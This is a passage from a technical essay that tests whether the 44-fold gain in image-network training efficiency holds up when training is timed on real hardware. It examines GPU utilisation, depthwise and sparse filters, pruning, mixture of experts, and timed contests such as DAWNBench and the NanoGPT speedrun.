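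Tan and Le also blame large images. GPU memory is fixed, so large images force small batches, which leave the GPU underused. When they trained EfficientNet-B6 on smaller images, training was up to 2.2 times faster with no loss of accuracy. They then repeated their automated search for a network design, but scored candidates on time per training step instead of FLOP. The winning networks trained up to four times faster than earlier ones. Much of the original EfficientNet's slowness therefore came from optimizing for FLOP.

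Rankings across the field also changed with the measure. In *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021), EfficientNets were the most accurate for a given number of FLOP, while Swin Transformers, a rival family of image networks, were the most accurate for a given speed on a V100. The paper also warns against treating speed as a neutral measure, because it depends on the hardware, the software framework and the programmer's skill. One could therefore argue that depthwise convolutions are a good idea that chip makers and library writers happened to neglect.

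This is partly true, as the Caffe results show, but later evidence suggests that the neglect was not the main problem. Masters and colleagues tested EfficientNet on the Graphcore IPU, a chip with over 900 MB of fast memory beside its arithmetic units, which sharply reduces the slowdown from low arithmetic intensity. Plain depthwise convolutions still turned less of their theoretical efficiency into speed than convolutions whose filters combined 16 channels. In EfficientNet-b0, these wider filters raised the FLOP count by about half without changing accuracy.

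In *LowFormer*, Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni (2024) repeated the comparison with newer software on an Nvidia A40. They built pairs of simple networks, one with depthwise convolutions and one with full convolutions, and chose the widths so that both ran at about the same speed.

| Multiply-adds, depthwise | Images/s, depthwise | Multiply-adds, full | Images/s, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 million | 5,025 | 887 million | 5,263 |
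| 750 million | 2,624 | 2,734 million | 2,617 |
| 809 million | 1,805 | 5,270 million | 1,886 |

The full convolutions did roughly four to six times the arithmetic in the same time. Nottebaum and colleagues also found that a layer with large grids and few channels can run at a third of the speed of one with small grids and many channels, though both do the same number of multiply-adds. GhostNetV2 is an extreme case, with only 183 million multiply-adds per image. Nottebaum and colleagues' largest network does about 33 times as many but processes three times as many images per second.

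Nvidia's H100 and B200 need about twice as many FLOP per byte as the older V100 to keep their matrix units busy. The V100 needs about 140 and the H100 needs 295. The B200 has a peak of about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of about 8 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 280. A depthwise layer with an intensity of 4.5 FLOP per byte would leave all three almost idle.

### Timing the 44-fold series

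These measurements make it possible to restate Hernandez and Brown's series in time. Bianco, Cadene and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmark Analysis of Representative Deep Neural Network Architectures*, timed more than 40 image networks on a Titan Xp, a fast consumer GPU, and on the Jetson TX1, a small board for robots and other devices. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *ShuffleNet*, timed several of the same networks on the processor of a phone. Combining these with the epoch counts gives

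speed-up = (90 / epochs to target) × (AlexNet's time per image / new network's time per image)

None of these papers includes this calculation, so the results are rough estimates. On the Titan Xp, with 64 images per batch, AlexNet takes 0.15 milliseconds per image, GoogLeNet 0.72, MobileNet v1 0.53 and ShuffleNet 0.56. GoogLeNet reached the target in 8 epochs, so its speed-up over AlexNet is (90 / 8) × (0.15 / 0.72), or about 2.3.

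EfficientNet-b0 is too recent to appear in the Titan Xp table, but its time can be estimated from ResNet-50's. ResNet-50 takes 1.34 milliseconds on the Titan Xp, and EfficientNet-b0 was 5% slower than ResNet-50 on the P40, which suggests about 1.41 milliseconds for EfficientNet-b0 on the Titan Xp.

| Network | Gain in operations | Speed-up, Titan Xp | Speed-up, Jetson TX1 | Speed-up, phone processor |
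|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | – |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 11 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 14 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 21 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 18 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 44 | 2.4 | – | – |

On the Titan Xp, nearly all of the improvement in training time came with GoogLeNet in 2014. Over the next five years, the operation count fell another tenfold, but training time hardly changed. ShuffleNet needed 21 times fewer operations than AlexNet but would have trained no faster.

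Utilisation accounts for the difference. Each network's nominal FLOP divided by its running time gives a speed, which is 85% of the card's peak of about 12 trillion FLOP/s for AlexNet, 46% for GoogLeNet, 18% for MobileNet, and 4 or 5% for ShuffleNet and EfficientNet-b0. AlexNet's figure is too high because Nvidia's software library has shortcuts for full convolutions that need fewer multiplications than the nominal count. VGG-16, which consists mostly of such layers, appears to run at 117% of the card's peak. The nominal count therefore overstates the work that a GPU does for the older designs, and it also doesn't measure how fast the GPU does that work.

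One weakness of the estimate is that it uses inference times and assumes that training slows every network down by the same factor. As a check, scaling up ResNet-RS-50's V100 training time from Bello and colleagues to match the arithmetic of an ordinary ResNet-50 makes EfficientNet-b0 about 10% faster than ResNet-50 instead of 5% slower, and raises its speed-up over AlexNet from 2.4 to about 2.8. Another weakness is that the P40 has slower memory than the Titan Xp, which probably makes EfficientNet look slower than it should in the bridge.

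MobileNet's time on the Titan Xp does not seem to include the slowdown from old software that Qin's team removed. Tripling its 0.53 milliseconds per image to allow for training gives 1.6 milliseconds, which is less than the 2.3 milliseconds that Qin's team reached in PyTorch after their fix, on a card of similar speed.

Bianco and colleagues' table also contains at least one apparent error. The time for a network called BN-Inception drops from 1.10 milliseconds to 0.13 when the batch grows from 8 images to 16, rises to 0.77 at 32 and falls to 0.13 again at 64. The rows used for the speed-up estimate change smoothly with batch size, apart from tiny variations. The paper does not give the width of its ShuffleNet. If that network was wider than the one Hernandez and Brown trained, the true speed-up is above 1.0.

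All of these could shift individual entries, perhaps by a factor of two. Only much larger errors would bring the Titan Xp column close to 44. The weaknesses of the original series also carry over. For example, starting the comparison from AlexNet's 62nd epoch instead of its 90th would cut EfficientNet's speed-up from 2.4 to about 1.7.

### Smaller chips keep more of the saving

The last column of the table is hypothetical, since nobody trains ImageNet networks on a phone, but it shows how much the answer depends on the hardware. A phone processor does much less arithmetic per byte of memory bandwidth than a large GPU, and it has no large matrix units to fill. On the Snapdragon 820 that Zhang and colleagues used, ShuffleNet ran 4.9 times faster than AlexNet with 5.1 times fewer operations. MobileNet ran 1.7 times faster than AlexNet with only 1.3 times fewer operations, so the operation count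 understated the speedup.

A half-width ShuffleNet, about as accurate as AlexNet, ran about 13 times faster, compared with the 18 times predicted from its operation count. Even on a phone, then, operation counts are an imperfect guide to speed. Within the ShuffleNet family, Zhang and colleagues found that cutting the operations fourfold usually made the network only about 2.6 times faster. Adding a small module that rescales the channels barely changed the operation count but made the network 25 to 40% slower.

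On the hardware they were designed for, MobileNet and ShuffleNet achieved most of the speedup implied by their lower operation counts. Operation counts are a suitable measure for phones, but using them to describe progress in training is a problem because training happens on large GPUs and TPUs.

### Progress that an operation count misses

Some advances save time without saving operations. One example is in attention, the part of a Transformer that scores each word in a text against every other word. The straightforward method writes the whole table of scores to main memory and reads it back, twice. With the common choice of 64 numbers per word, it does about 256 FLOP and moves 8 bytes for each score, an arithmetic intensity of 32 FLOP per byte. At that intensity, an H100 can reach at most 11% of its peak.

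FlashAttention, a method from 2022, works through the table in blocks small enough to stay in the chip's fast memory. It recalculates the scores for the backward pass of training instead of fetching them. It gives the same results up to rounding and takes less time, even though it does more operations. Hernandez and Brown's measure counts operations, so by that measure FlashAttention would be slightly less efficient.

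The Transformer gained speed in a similar way. An LSTM, the usual network for translation before 2017, reads a sentence one word at a time. At each step, the chip uses each weight for one multiply-add per sentence in the batch. If it has to fetch the weights from main memory for each step, a batch of 64 sentences gives an intensity of at most 64 FLOP per byte, about a fifth of what an H100 needs. In training, a Transformer processes all the words in the batch together. If the 64 sentences have 50 words each, the chip uses each weight for 3,200 words per fetch, which is usually enough to keep the matrix units busy.

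Larger batches and code that keeps the weights on the chip help an LSTM, but each step still has to wait for the one before it, whereas a Transformer can process all the positions in a training sequence at once. The 61-fold saving in operations that Hernandez and Brown found in translation doesn't include this advantage, so if utilisation is the only other difference, it probably understates how much faster the Transformer trained.

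### When the objection holds

Operation counts are most misleading for comparing designs whose arithmetic intensities differ widely, on a chip with far more arithmetic capacity than memory bandwidth. They are much more reliable for comparing designs of one kind. Dehghani and colleagues timed four versions of the Vision Transformer, an image network that consists mostly of dense matrix multiplications. The versions differ only in how finely they divide the image. The version with the coarsest division did 84 times fewer FLOP than the one with the finest and ran 65 times faster. Fernandez and colleagues likewise found the time per FLOP reasonably consistent for the main operations in ResNet-50 and in BERT, a language model. Large language models also do most of their arithmetic in dense matrix multiplications, so operation counts are a better guide to running time for them than for the image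 networks of 2017 to 2019.

The objection is right about the 44-fold total but not about every part of it. EfficientNet-b0 needs 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet, and that saving carries over fully to training time. It also uses half as many operations per image, but on the Titan Xp it takes about nine times as long to process each one, which cancels most of the time saved by training for fewer epochs.

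However, someone who cared about time would not have chosen that network, so re-timing the networks that set records for low operation counts does not show how fast the best alternative was. ResNet-18, a small dense network from 2015, takes 0.38 milliseconds per image on the Titan Xp. The series does not include its epoch count, but ResNet-50's compute total implies that ResNet-50 reached AlexNet's accuracy in about 8 epochs. If ResNet-18 also needed about 8, it would have trained about 4.4 times faster than AlexNet, nearly twice EfficientNet's speed-up, even without the tuning for speed that entrants in timed competitions do.

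## How much of the gain comes from sparsity?

The critic on LessWrong also argued that sparsity techniques already offered the 44-fold saving. This is partly right. Filters with missing connections probably account for a factor of two to five, and at least one researcher had tried them in AlexNet by 2013. Most of the remaining gain came from other changes, several of which appeared only in 2015 or later.

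### Kinds of sparsity

A dense layer connects every input channel to every output channel. Sparse designs depart from this in four main ways.

| Kind | What the network leaves out | What sets the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Single weights, in any position | Training, which shows which weights matter least |
| Grouped and depthwise filters | Connections between channels | The designer, before training |
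| 2:4 sparsity | Two of every four neighboring values | Training, within a format the chip can exploit |
| Mixture of experts | Whole blocks of the network, for a given input | A small routing network |

The speedup from sparsity depends as much on how regular the pattern of missing connections is as on how many are missing, because GPUs are fast at multiplying whole blocks of numbers and slow at looking up scattered ones. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) gives an extreme example for a single layer the size of one in a small language model. The compressed version consisted of a small dense part plus scattered weights, with only 5% of the positions filled. It used less than half the memory of the dense layer but took 37 times as long to run.

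### The saving from depthwise filters

Suppose a filter of width k moves over a grid of f × f positions, with M channels coming in and N going out. A full convolution needs k² × M × N × f² multiply-adds. A depthwise convolution needs k² × M × f², and the pointwise convolution that follows it needs M × N × f². Dividing the cost of the pair by the cost of the full convolution gives

(k² × M × f² + M × N × f²) / (k² × M × N × f²) = 1/N + 1/k²

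For a 3×3 filter, the second term is 1/9, so the saving approaches ninefold as the number of output channels grows. It is 7-fold with 32 output channels and 8.8-fold with 512. In *MobileNets*, Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017) give the example of a layer with 512 channels in and out on a 14×14 grid, where the count falls from 462 million multiply-adds to 52.3 million. They also compared two versions of the whole network. The version with full convolutions used 4,866 million multiply-adds per image, and its first guess was right 71.7% of the time. The depthwise version used 569 million, 8.6 times fewer, and its first guess was right 70.6% of the time.

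Pointwise convolutions account for 95% of MobileNet's remaining arithmetic, so further savings have to come from them. ShuffleNet splits the channels into groups and connects each output only to the inputs in its own group, which divides the arithmetic in a pointwise layer by the number of groups. But this stops information from passing between groups. Zhang and colleagues solved this by shuffling the channels between layers. With eight groups, the shuffle cut the error rate from 37.6% to 32.4%. The sparser pattern therefore needed a new idea to work well.

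### Was sparsity already an old idea?

If sparsity was already known in 2012, a fair baseline for that year would include it, and the later networks just applied it more thoroughly. The history supports this argument. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), the paper that introduced GoogLeNet, reports that convolutional networks before AlexNet commonly used random, sparse tables of connections between channels. AlexNet returned to full connections because they suited parallel hardware, but it was not entirely dense. Zhang and colleagues point out that its designers used grouped filters to spread the network over two GPUs.

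The best evidence for the critic is in *Xception* (Chollet, 2016), which reports that Laurent Sifre put depthwise separable convolutions into AlexNet itself in 2013, as an intern at Google Brain. The modified network was slightly more accurate, much smaller and much quicker to converge. Sifre presented the work in 2014, three years before MobileNet and ShuffleNet. Hernandez and Brown's series, which shows no progress between 2014 and 2017 and then a rapid rise, therefore dates part of the gain too late.

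But dense layers were a sensible choice in 2012 for anyone who wanted training to finish in days. Szegedy and colleagues judged that on the computers of their day, irregular sparse matrices would not save time even with 100 times fewer operations, because fetching scattered numbers from memory took too long. AlexNet is thus a reasonable baseline for running time but a weak one for operation counts such as the 44-fold figure.

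### Splitting up the 44-fold gain

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown attribute the gain to sparsity, batch normalization, residual connections, better scaling and automated search. Batch normalization speeds up training by rescaling the activations inside a network to keep them in a steady range. A residual connection makes deep networks easier to train by adding a block's input to its output. Hernandez and Brown ran a few tests of their own but relied mainly on indirect evidence, including what each network's designers credited for the gain.

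| Cause | Comparison behind the figure | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | An Inception network with and without it | 14 |
| Sparsity | GoogLeNet against AlexNet | 4.3 |
| Scaling | ResNet-50 shrunk to suit the target | 2.1 |
| Automated search | EfficientNet-b0 against ShuffleNet v2 | 1.8 |
| Residual connections | None | – |

These factors multiply to about 230, far more than 44, so they must overlap or depend on the network. Hernandez and Brown warn that such gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict.

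The estimate for sparsity starts from GoogLeNet, whose designers named sparsity as their inspiration. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and ShuffleNet v2 needed 25 times less. If ShuffleNet's gain came only from sparsity, batch normalization and residual connections, then sparsity could account for a factor of at least 4.3, leaving at most 5.8 for batch normalization and residual connections combined.

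GoogLeNet is a poor measure of what sparsity can do, however. Its whole gain comes from needing only 8 epochs, and VGG-11, a dense network from the same year, needed only 12. GoogLeNet does use much less compute per image than VGG-11, but mainly because it squeezes many channels into a few before applying its large filters. For example, one of its modules applies 96 filters of size 5×5 to 256 channels. This would take 482 million multiply-adds if done directly, but squeezing the 256 channels down to 32 first reduces the total to 67 million. Both steps are dense. Szegedy and colleagues present the squeeze as a separate idea from sparsity, and they doubt that their guiding principle explains the network's success.

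A better test is to compare sparse networks with good dense ones from the same period. The shrunken ResNet-50 has batch normalization and residual connections, but its channels are fully connected. It needed about 4.7 times less compute than AlexNet, a slightly larger reduction than GoogLeNet's. ShuffleNet v2 needed about five times less compute than the shrunken ResNet-50. That factor of five is probably an upper estimate of the gain from ShuffleNet's sparse filters, since it includes the effects of every other difference between the two designs, and a smaller ResNet might have needed less compute than this one.

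Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They kept ShuffleNet's overall layout, swapped in other building blocks, and adjusted the number of channels so that every version used about 140 million multiply-adds per image.

| Building block | Connections between channels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-like | Dense | 50.7% |
| ResNet | Dense | 37.3% |
| Xception-like | Depthwise | 33.6% |
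| ResNeXt | Grouped | 33.3% |
| ShuffleNet | Depthwise and grouped | 32.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing one dense block with another, the ResNet block, which has residual connections and reduces the number of channels before the 3×3 filter. This replacement cuts the error by 13 percentage points, and the sparse blocks cut it by up to 5 more.

With 38 million multiply-adds, the best ShuffleNet had an error of 41.6%, close to AlexNet's. The ResNet version had an error of 48.8% at 38 million and 37.3% at 140 million, so it would need roughly 86 million to match ShuffleNet. The sparse filters therefore cut the operations per image by a factor of about 2.3. This is much less than MobileNet's factor of 8.6, because the dense network MobileNet was compared with used full 3×3 filters on all its channels, while the ResNet block already avoided most of that computation.

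Grouping filters doesn't always save much compute. ResNeXt-50, which is roughly a ResNet-50 with grouped filters, needed 97% as much compute as ResNet-50 to reach AlexNet's accuracy. It uses the operations saved by grouping for extra channels, which help its final accuracy more than its early progress.

Sparse filters also explain little of EfficientNet's 22-fold saving in epochs. In Hernandez and Brown's data, the dense VGG-11 and ResNets took 7 to 15 epochs to reach the target, while the sparse MobileNets and ShuffleNets took 11 to 24. MobileNetV2 (2018) is the closest comparison. It also uses depthwise filters, and it needs slightly fewer operations per image than EfficientNet-b0, but it took 16 epochs and EfficientNet-b0 took 4. That fourfold difference must come from something other than sparsity, such as the automated search or the training recipe.

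If we grant the critic a 2012 baseline that is 4.3 times more efficient, the 44-fold gain shrinks to about 10-fold, roughly the same as the 11-fold gain from Moore's law. With the smaller estimate of 2.3, it shrinks to about 19-fold. Both calculations assume that the savings multiply, which they may not. The objection can remove algorithms' lead over hardware in this comparison, but a large algorithmic gain remains.

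### Did pruning ever make training cheaper?

Pruning is much older than depthwise filters. Around 1990, a method called Optimal Brain Damage estimated how much each weight contributed to a network's performance and removed the least useful ones. If pruning had reduced the compute needed for training, it would be a strong reason to call AlexNet a wasteful baseline.

Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, pruned AlexNet. They trained the network, deleted every weight below a threshold, retrained what was left, and repeated the last two steps. The number of weights fell ninefold, from 61 million to 6.7 million, with no loss of accuracy, but the arithmetic needed to run the network fell only threefold. Most of AlexNet's weights are in its last three layers, which do little of the arithmetic. The convolutional layers do most of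 it, and pruning them reduced the network's accuracy sooner.

Pruning more than tripled AlexNet's total training time. The original network took 75 hours to train on a Titan X GPU, and retraining the pruned one took another 173. Han and colleagues did not see this as a problem, because they meant pruning for finished networks that were about to go into use. But the added training means their method could not have reduced the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

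Later researchers tried to avoid the dense stage. In dynamic sparse training, a network starts with most of its connections missing, and the method periodically removes some weak connections and adds new ones elsewhere. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of methods for both training and running sparse networks, draws on more than 300 papers. In theory, a layer that keeps a tenth of its weights needs about a tenth of the arithmetic.

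In practice, most of the saving from sparsity did not reduce running time. Sui, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) explain in *BARTER* that existing methods set the missing weights to zero but leave the matrices at full size, so ordinary GPU code still multiplies by the zeros. *HASTE* (2026) likewise describes many sparse training methods as simulations of sparsity on dense matrices.

Custom GPU code can recover some of the saving if the remaining weights form a regular pattern. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) arranges them along diagonals. Training ran 1.59 times faster than for the dense network with 90% of the weights missing, but very slightly slower with 60% missing. Inference ran up to 3.1 times faster at 90% sparsity.

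BARTER instead deletes whole channels and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) and copies useful ones in other layers. This makes the matrices smaller, so ordinary code runs the network faster. On small image networks, Sui and colleagues measured training up to 6.29 times faster than with earlier sparse methods. Those methods ran about as slowly as dense training, or slower, so this comparison is a poor measure of the gain over a well-chosen dense network. A network with small, full matrices is also hard to distinguish from a small dense one.

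Even when running a trained network, sparsity gives a smaller speedup than the share of missing weights suggests. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) removed weights from a billion-parameter language model. It removed them in square blocks, which suit a GPU better than scattered gaps. The model ran about 1.3 times faster with 70% of the weights missing and 1.6 times faster with 95% missing.

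Pruning therefore gives the critic's case little support. The idea was already old by 2012, but the method that worked on AlexNet made training longer. The sparse training methods that do save time are recent, and they reduce training time much less than they reduce arithmetic.

### Sparsity in the hardware figures

Chip makers also count sparsity as progress. Nvidia quotes a doubled speed for the H100 that applies only with 2:4 sparsity, which its data-centre GPUs have supported since the A100 generation. In this scheme, two of every four neighboring values must be zero. The chip skips those and stores the other two with their positions.

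Using that figure in a hardware trend causes two problems. First, if the trend uses dense speeds for older chips and sparse speeds for newer ones, the switch adds a factor of two, as much as Moore's law adds in two years. Second, the same saving can be counted twice. Suppose a study finds that a network needs half the operations because half its weights are zero, and a hardware trend counts the chip as twice as fast because it skips those zeros. Multiplying the two gives a fourfold gain, but the actual speedup is at most twofold.

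Users get less than the advertised doubling of speed. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) measured speed-ups of 1.4 to 1.5 times for single matrix multiplications in the 2:4 format on Nvidia GPUs. The paper applies the format to a language model's feed-forward layers, which process each word separately and can account for about half of the training arithmetic. If half the work runs 1.5 times faster, the whole run takes 0.5 + 0.5/1.5 = 0.83 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.2. This matches the paper's estimate for a model with 405 billion parameters.

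The zeros also reduce the model's quality somewhat. In a model with a billion parameters, making the feed-forward weights sparse throughout training raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.758 to 2.844. Madhyastha and colleagues therefore combined sparse training steps with ordinary dense ones. Over 90% of the activations in their design are zero, so they also used a second sparse format that multiplies matrices about six times faster. With 30,000 sparse steps followed by 30,000 dense ones, the billion-parameter model matched the dense model's loss. They calculated a speed-up of 1.35 times for the whole run from timings of single multiplications.

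Their speed-up of 1.39 for a model with 7 billion parameters can't be right for the schedule they describe. That run had 10,000 sparse steps and 38,000 dense ones. Even if the sparse steps took no time, the run could be at most 48/38, or 1.26, times as fast. With their estimate that a sparse step is 2.2 times as fast as a dense one, the speed-up is about 1.13.

### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts is the kind of sparsity that has become important in large language models. The network has several versions of a layer, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Each expert is an ordinary dense block, so the GPU can still multiply large matrices. The amount of arithmetic depends on the parameters a token uses, called active parameters, while the memory needed depends on all the parameters.

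Comparisons that count only arithmetic overstate the gain from sparsity because they ignore memory. DeepSeekMoE, for example, has 16 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active for each token. It performs about as well as a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. Based on active parameters, the dense model needs about 2.8 times as much arithmetic per token, but DeepSeekMoE has 2.3 times as many parameters to store.

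In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) tried to compare mixture-of-experts and dense models more strictly, using the same total parameters, training compute and data for both. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. At both sizes, the best results came from models that activated about 20% of their parameters for each token.

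The mixture of experts uses only a fifth of its parameters at each step, so it does far less arithmetic per token and can train on 4.6 times as much text with the same compute. At 2 billion parameters, it predicted new text slightly better than the dense model, by 0.0064 bits per character. It was 0.0049 bits per character worse than a dense model trained with 1.8 times the compute. Interpolating between the two dense models suggests that the mixture of experts performed as well as a dense model trained with about 1.4 times the compute, which is a modest gain.

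The result was better at 7 billion parameters, where the mixture of experts beat a dense model trained with 1.9 times the compute on 12 of 16 tests, including school mathematics and general knowledge. However, it had again been trained on much more text. When Li and colleagues limited it to as much unique text as the dense models had and repeated that text several times, it won on 4 of the 16 tests and tied on one. It still predicted new text better than a dense model trained with equal compute, so it keeps an advantage when compute and unique text are both equal, but much of the benefit depends on having more data.

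These gains are measured in FLOP, and the savings in training time are usually smaller because mixtures of experts achieve lower utilisation. The experts often sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them, and some experts receive more tokens than others. Dividing the tokens among experts also makes the matrix multiplications smaller. Li and colleagues included the dense models with nearly twice the compute partly to allow for this lower utilisation. By the interpolated figure, the 2-billion-parameter mixture saves training time only if its utilisation is more than about 70% of the dense model's. At 7 billion parameters, with enough fresh text, the mixture could break even at about half the dense model's utilisation.

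The hardware demands are different once the model is in use. All the experts have to stay in GPU memory, and the chip has to fetch the ones it needs. When a batch contains many tokens, together they may use nearly every expert, so the chip has to fetch most of the parameters even though each token uses only a fifth of them.

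## How much faster is training when it is timed on fixed hardware?

Timed contests measure training speed directly. The organisers choose a data set and a level of performance, and entrants compete to train a network to that level in the least time. Using fewer operations does not improve an entrant's time if the chip sits idle instead.

Training times are comparable only when measured on the same hardware. They depend so heavily on the exact chips and software that Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022), in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, call comparing them across papers "dubious at best". FLOP counts don't depend on the chips or software, but they were a poor guide to time in the paper's tests on an A100. Splitting each layer of ResNet-50 into two thinner ones reduced the FLOP count but slowed the network down, while removing batch normalization barely changed the count but made the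 network much faster.

### DAWNBench and the 184-fold fall in cost

DAWNBench was a contest run by Stanford's DAWN research group, with entries from October 2017 to March 2020. In its ImageNet event, all entrants used the same photographs and had to reach a top-5 accuracy of 93%, which is about ResNet-50's level. They could choose everything else, including the network, the software and the number of chips. The group ranked entries by training time and by cost at public cloud prices.

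Hernandez and Brown cite a 184-fold reduction in the dollar cost of reaching this level "since 2017". The cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in eleven months. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, dates the reduction from October 2017 to September 2018, and the results in Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training* match. But Dorner points out that another entry from October 2017 cost only $1,113, which would make the reduction 88-fold.

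Even those two starting costs are doubtful. They imply hourly prices of $7.20 for a machine with four M60 chips and $4.56 for one with eight K80s, and these prices may have been swapped. If so, the reduction would be 117-fold or 139-fold.

By the published figures, the 184-fold reduction in cost combines a 118-fold reduction in training time with a 1.6-fold reduction in the hourly price. Several changes contributed to the shorter training time. The $2,323 entry trained ResNet-152 on four M60 GPUs, while the $12.60 entry used one Google Cloud TPU to train ResNet-50, which needs about a third as much arithmetic per image. The software and training schedule also changed, and no pair of entries isolates each cause.

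Other entries come much closer to a fair test, because they trained the same network on the same type of machine.

| Machine | Date | Time to train ResNet-50 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, eight V100s | January 2018 | 14 h 38 min | $358 |
| Amazon, eight V100s | April 2018 | 2 h 57 min | $72 |
| Amazon, eight V100s | February 2019 | 1 h 45 min | $43 |
| Google Cloud TPU | March 2018 | 12 h 27 min | $82 |
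| Google Cloud TPU | April 2018 | 8 h 53 min | $59 |
| Google Cloud TPU | September 2018 | 2 h 45 min | $12.60 |

On the Amazon machine, training became 8.4 times faster in 13 months. The hourly price stayed at $24.48, so the cost of training fell by the same factor. On the Cloud TPU, training became 4.5 times faster in six months. The hourly price also fell, from about $6.60 to $4.60, so the cost of training fell by a factor of 6.5.

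Cloud prices can badly distort the cost figures. The official table lists a cost of $72.40 for the April 2018 run on the Amazon machine by fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. The group's post, *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), gives about a third of that, because the official results did not use the price fast.ai actually paid.

### How much of DAWNBench was better use of the chip?

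The January 2018 entry left most of the V100s' capacity unused. If it trained for the usual 90 epochs, it did about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Eight V100s have a combined peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when they use their matrix units, so over 14.6 hours the run averaged about 5% of that peak. The run could have been many times faster with the same amount of arithmetic.

By March 2020, Alibaba's cloud team had trained ResNet-50 to the target in 21 minutes 38 seconds, for $7.43, on a single machine that also had eight V100s, about 41 times faster than the January 2018 run. Better utilisation can explain only part of this speedup, because even at their full peak the chips could have done only 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that time, less than half of what 90 ordinary epochs take. If the chips ran at a more plausible 40% of peak, the Alibaba run did about a fifth of the arithmetic of 90 ordinary epochs, and better utilisation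 accounts for the remaining factor of seven or eight. Entrants could cut the arithmetic by training for fewer epochs or on smaller images.

The V100 was a new chip in 2017, and programmers had to switch to 16-bit numbers to use its matrix units. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) examined which techniques mattered in the best entry to a smaller contest on the CIFAR-10 images. High performance required the chip's matrix units, software that could use them, and a training schedule that stayed stable with large batches. It is hard to attribute this kind of gain to either hardware or algorithms. The gain is also limited, because a program that uses 5% of a chip can become at most 20 times faster by using the rest.

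The most dramatic DAWNBench figure compares very different machines. Dorner notes that training time fell 808-fold within the same eleven months, from 10 days 4 hours to 18 minutes. The slower run used eight K80s and the faster one 128 V100s. The 16-fold increase in chips explains a factor of 16 at most, which leaves a factor of at least 50 for the faster chips, the switch from ResNet-152 to ResNet-50, and changes in software and training. The extra chips contributed less than 16-fold, because adding machines sped up training very little. In September 2018, one team needed 18 minutes 53 seconds with eight machines and 18 minutes 6 seconds with sixteen, at nearly twice the cost.

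Entrants competing on time mostly kept a dense network and improved how they trained it. Almost every entry after 2017 used ResNet-50 or a close relative, although networks with lower FLOP counts were available. EfficientNet, for example, had been public for most of a year when Alibaba set its record. The main exception was AmoebaNet, which came from an automated search. In April 2018 it trained 19% faster than ResNet-50 on a Cloud TPU, but five months later a better-tuned ResNet-50 was 2.7 times faster than AmoebaNet had been.

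### The NanoGPT speedrun

A newer contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, does fix the hardware. Entrants train a language model as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100s. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets the target at a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27, on a geometric average. The target comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's replication of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Karpathy's run took 45 minutes.

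Entrants may change the network, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the batch size and the code, but not the stream of training text. Because results vary from run to run, entrants must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target at the 1% significance level. The timing excludes compilation, which in early 2025 took about five minutes, longer than the training itself.

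METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, reports that 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026, cutting the time to 1.43 minutes. On 28 October 2026, when the record was 39.9 seconds, Herman Brunborg announced a run of 6.7 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the steps since January 2025, and Jordan's record table lists the earlier ones. The table below shows some of the larger steps and a few typical small ones. The last column is approximate because many records combine several changes.

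| Change | Before | After | Speed-up | Main saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, newer encoding of word positions | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.43 | Fewer tokens |
| Muon, a new optimiser | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26 | Fewer tokens |
| Newer activation function, normalised attention, zero starting weights | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.47 | Fewer tokens |
| Muon's calculations shared among the GPUs | 15.2 min | 13.1 min | 1.16 | Better code |
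| Extra shortcuts between layers | 10.8 min | 8.2 min | 1.32 | Fewer tokens |
| FlexAttention, a faster way to run selective attention | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 1.43 | Better code |
| 8-bit numbers in the output layer, adjusted learning rate | 204 s | 188.5 s | 1.08 | Lower precision |
| First feed-forward layer removed | 163.9 s | 163 s | 1.01 | Less work per token |
| Lookup table for pairs of tokens | 104.9 s | 99.3 s | 1.06 | Fewer tokens |
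| Narrower attention vectors, more 8-bit arithmetic | 73.8 s | 67.8 s | 1.09 | Less work per token, lower precision |
| Fewer layers, larger lookup table, new optimiser, more 8-bit arithmetic | 67.56 s | 39.9 s | 1.69 | All of these |
| Hints from a large table of phrases | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 5.95 | Less training |

### Fewer tokens or faster processing?

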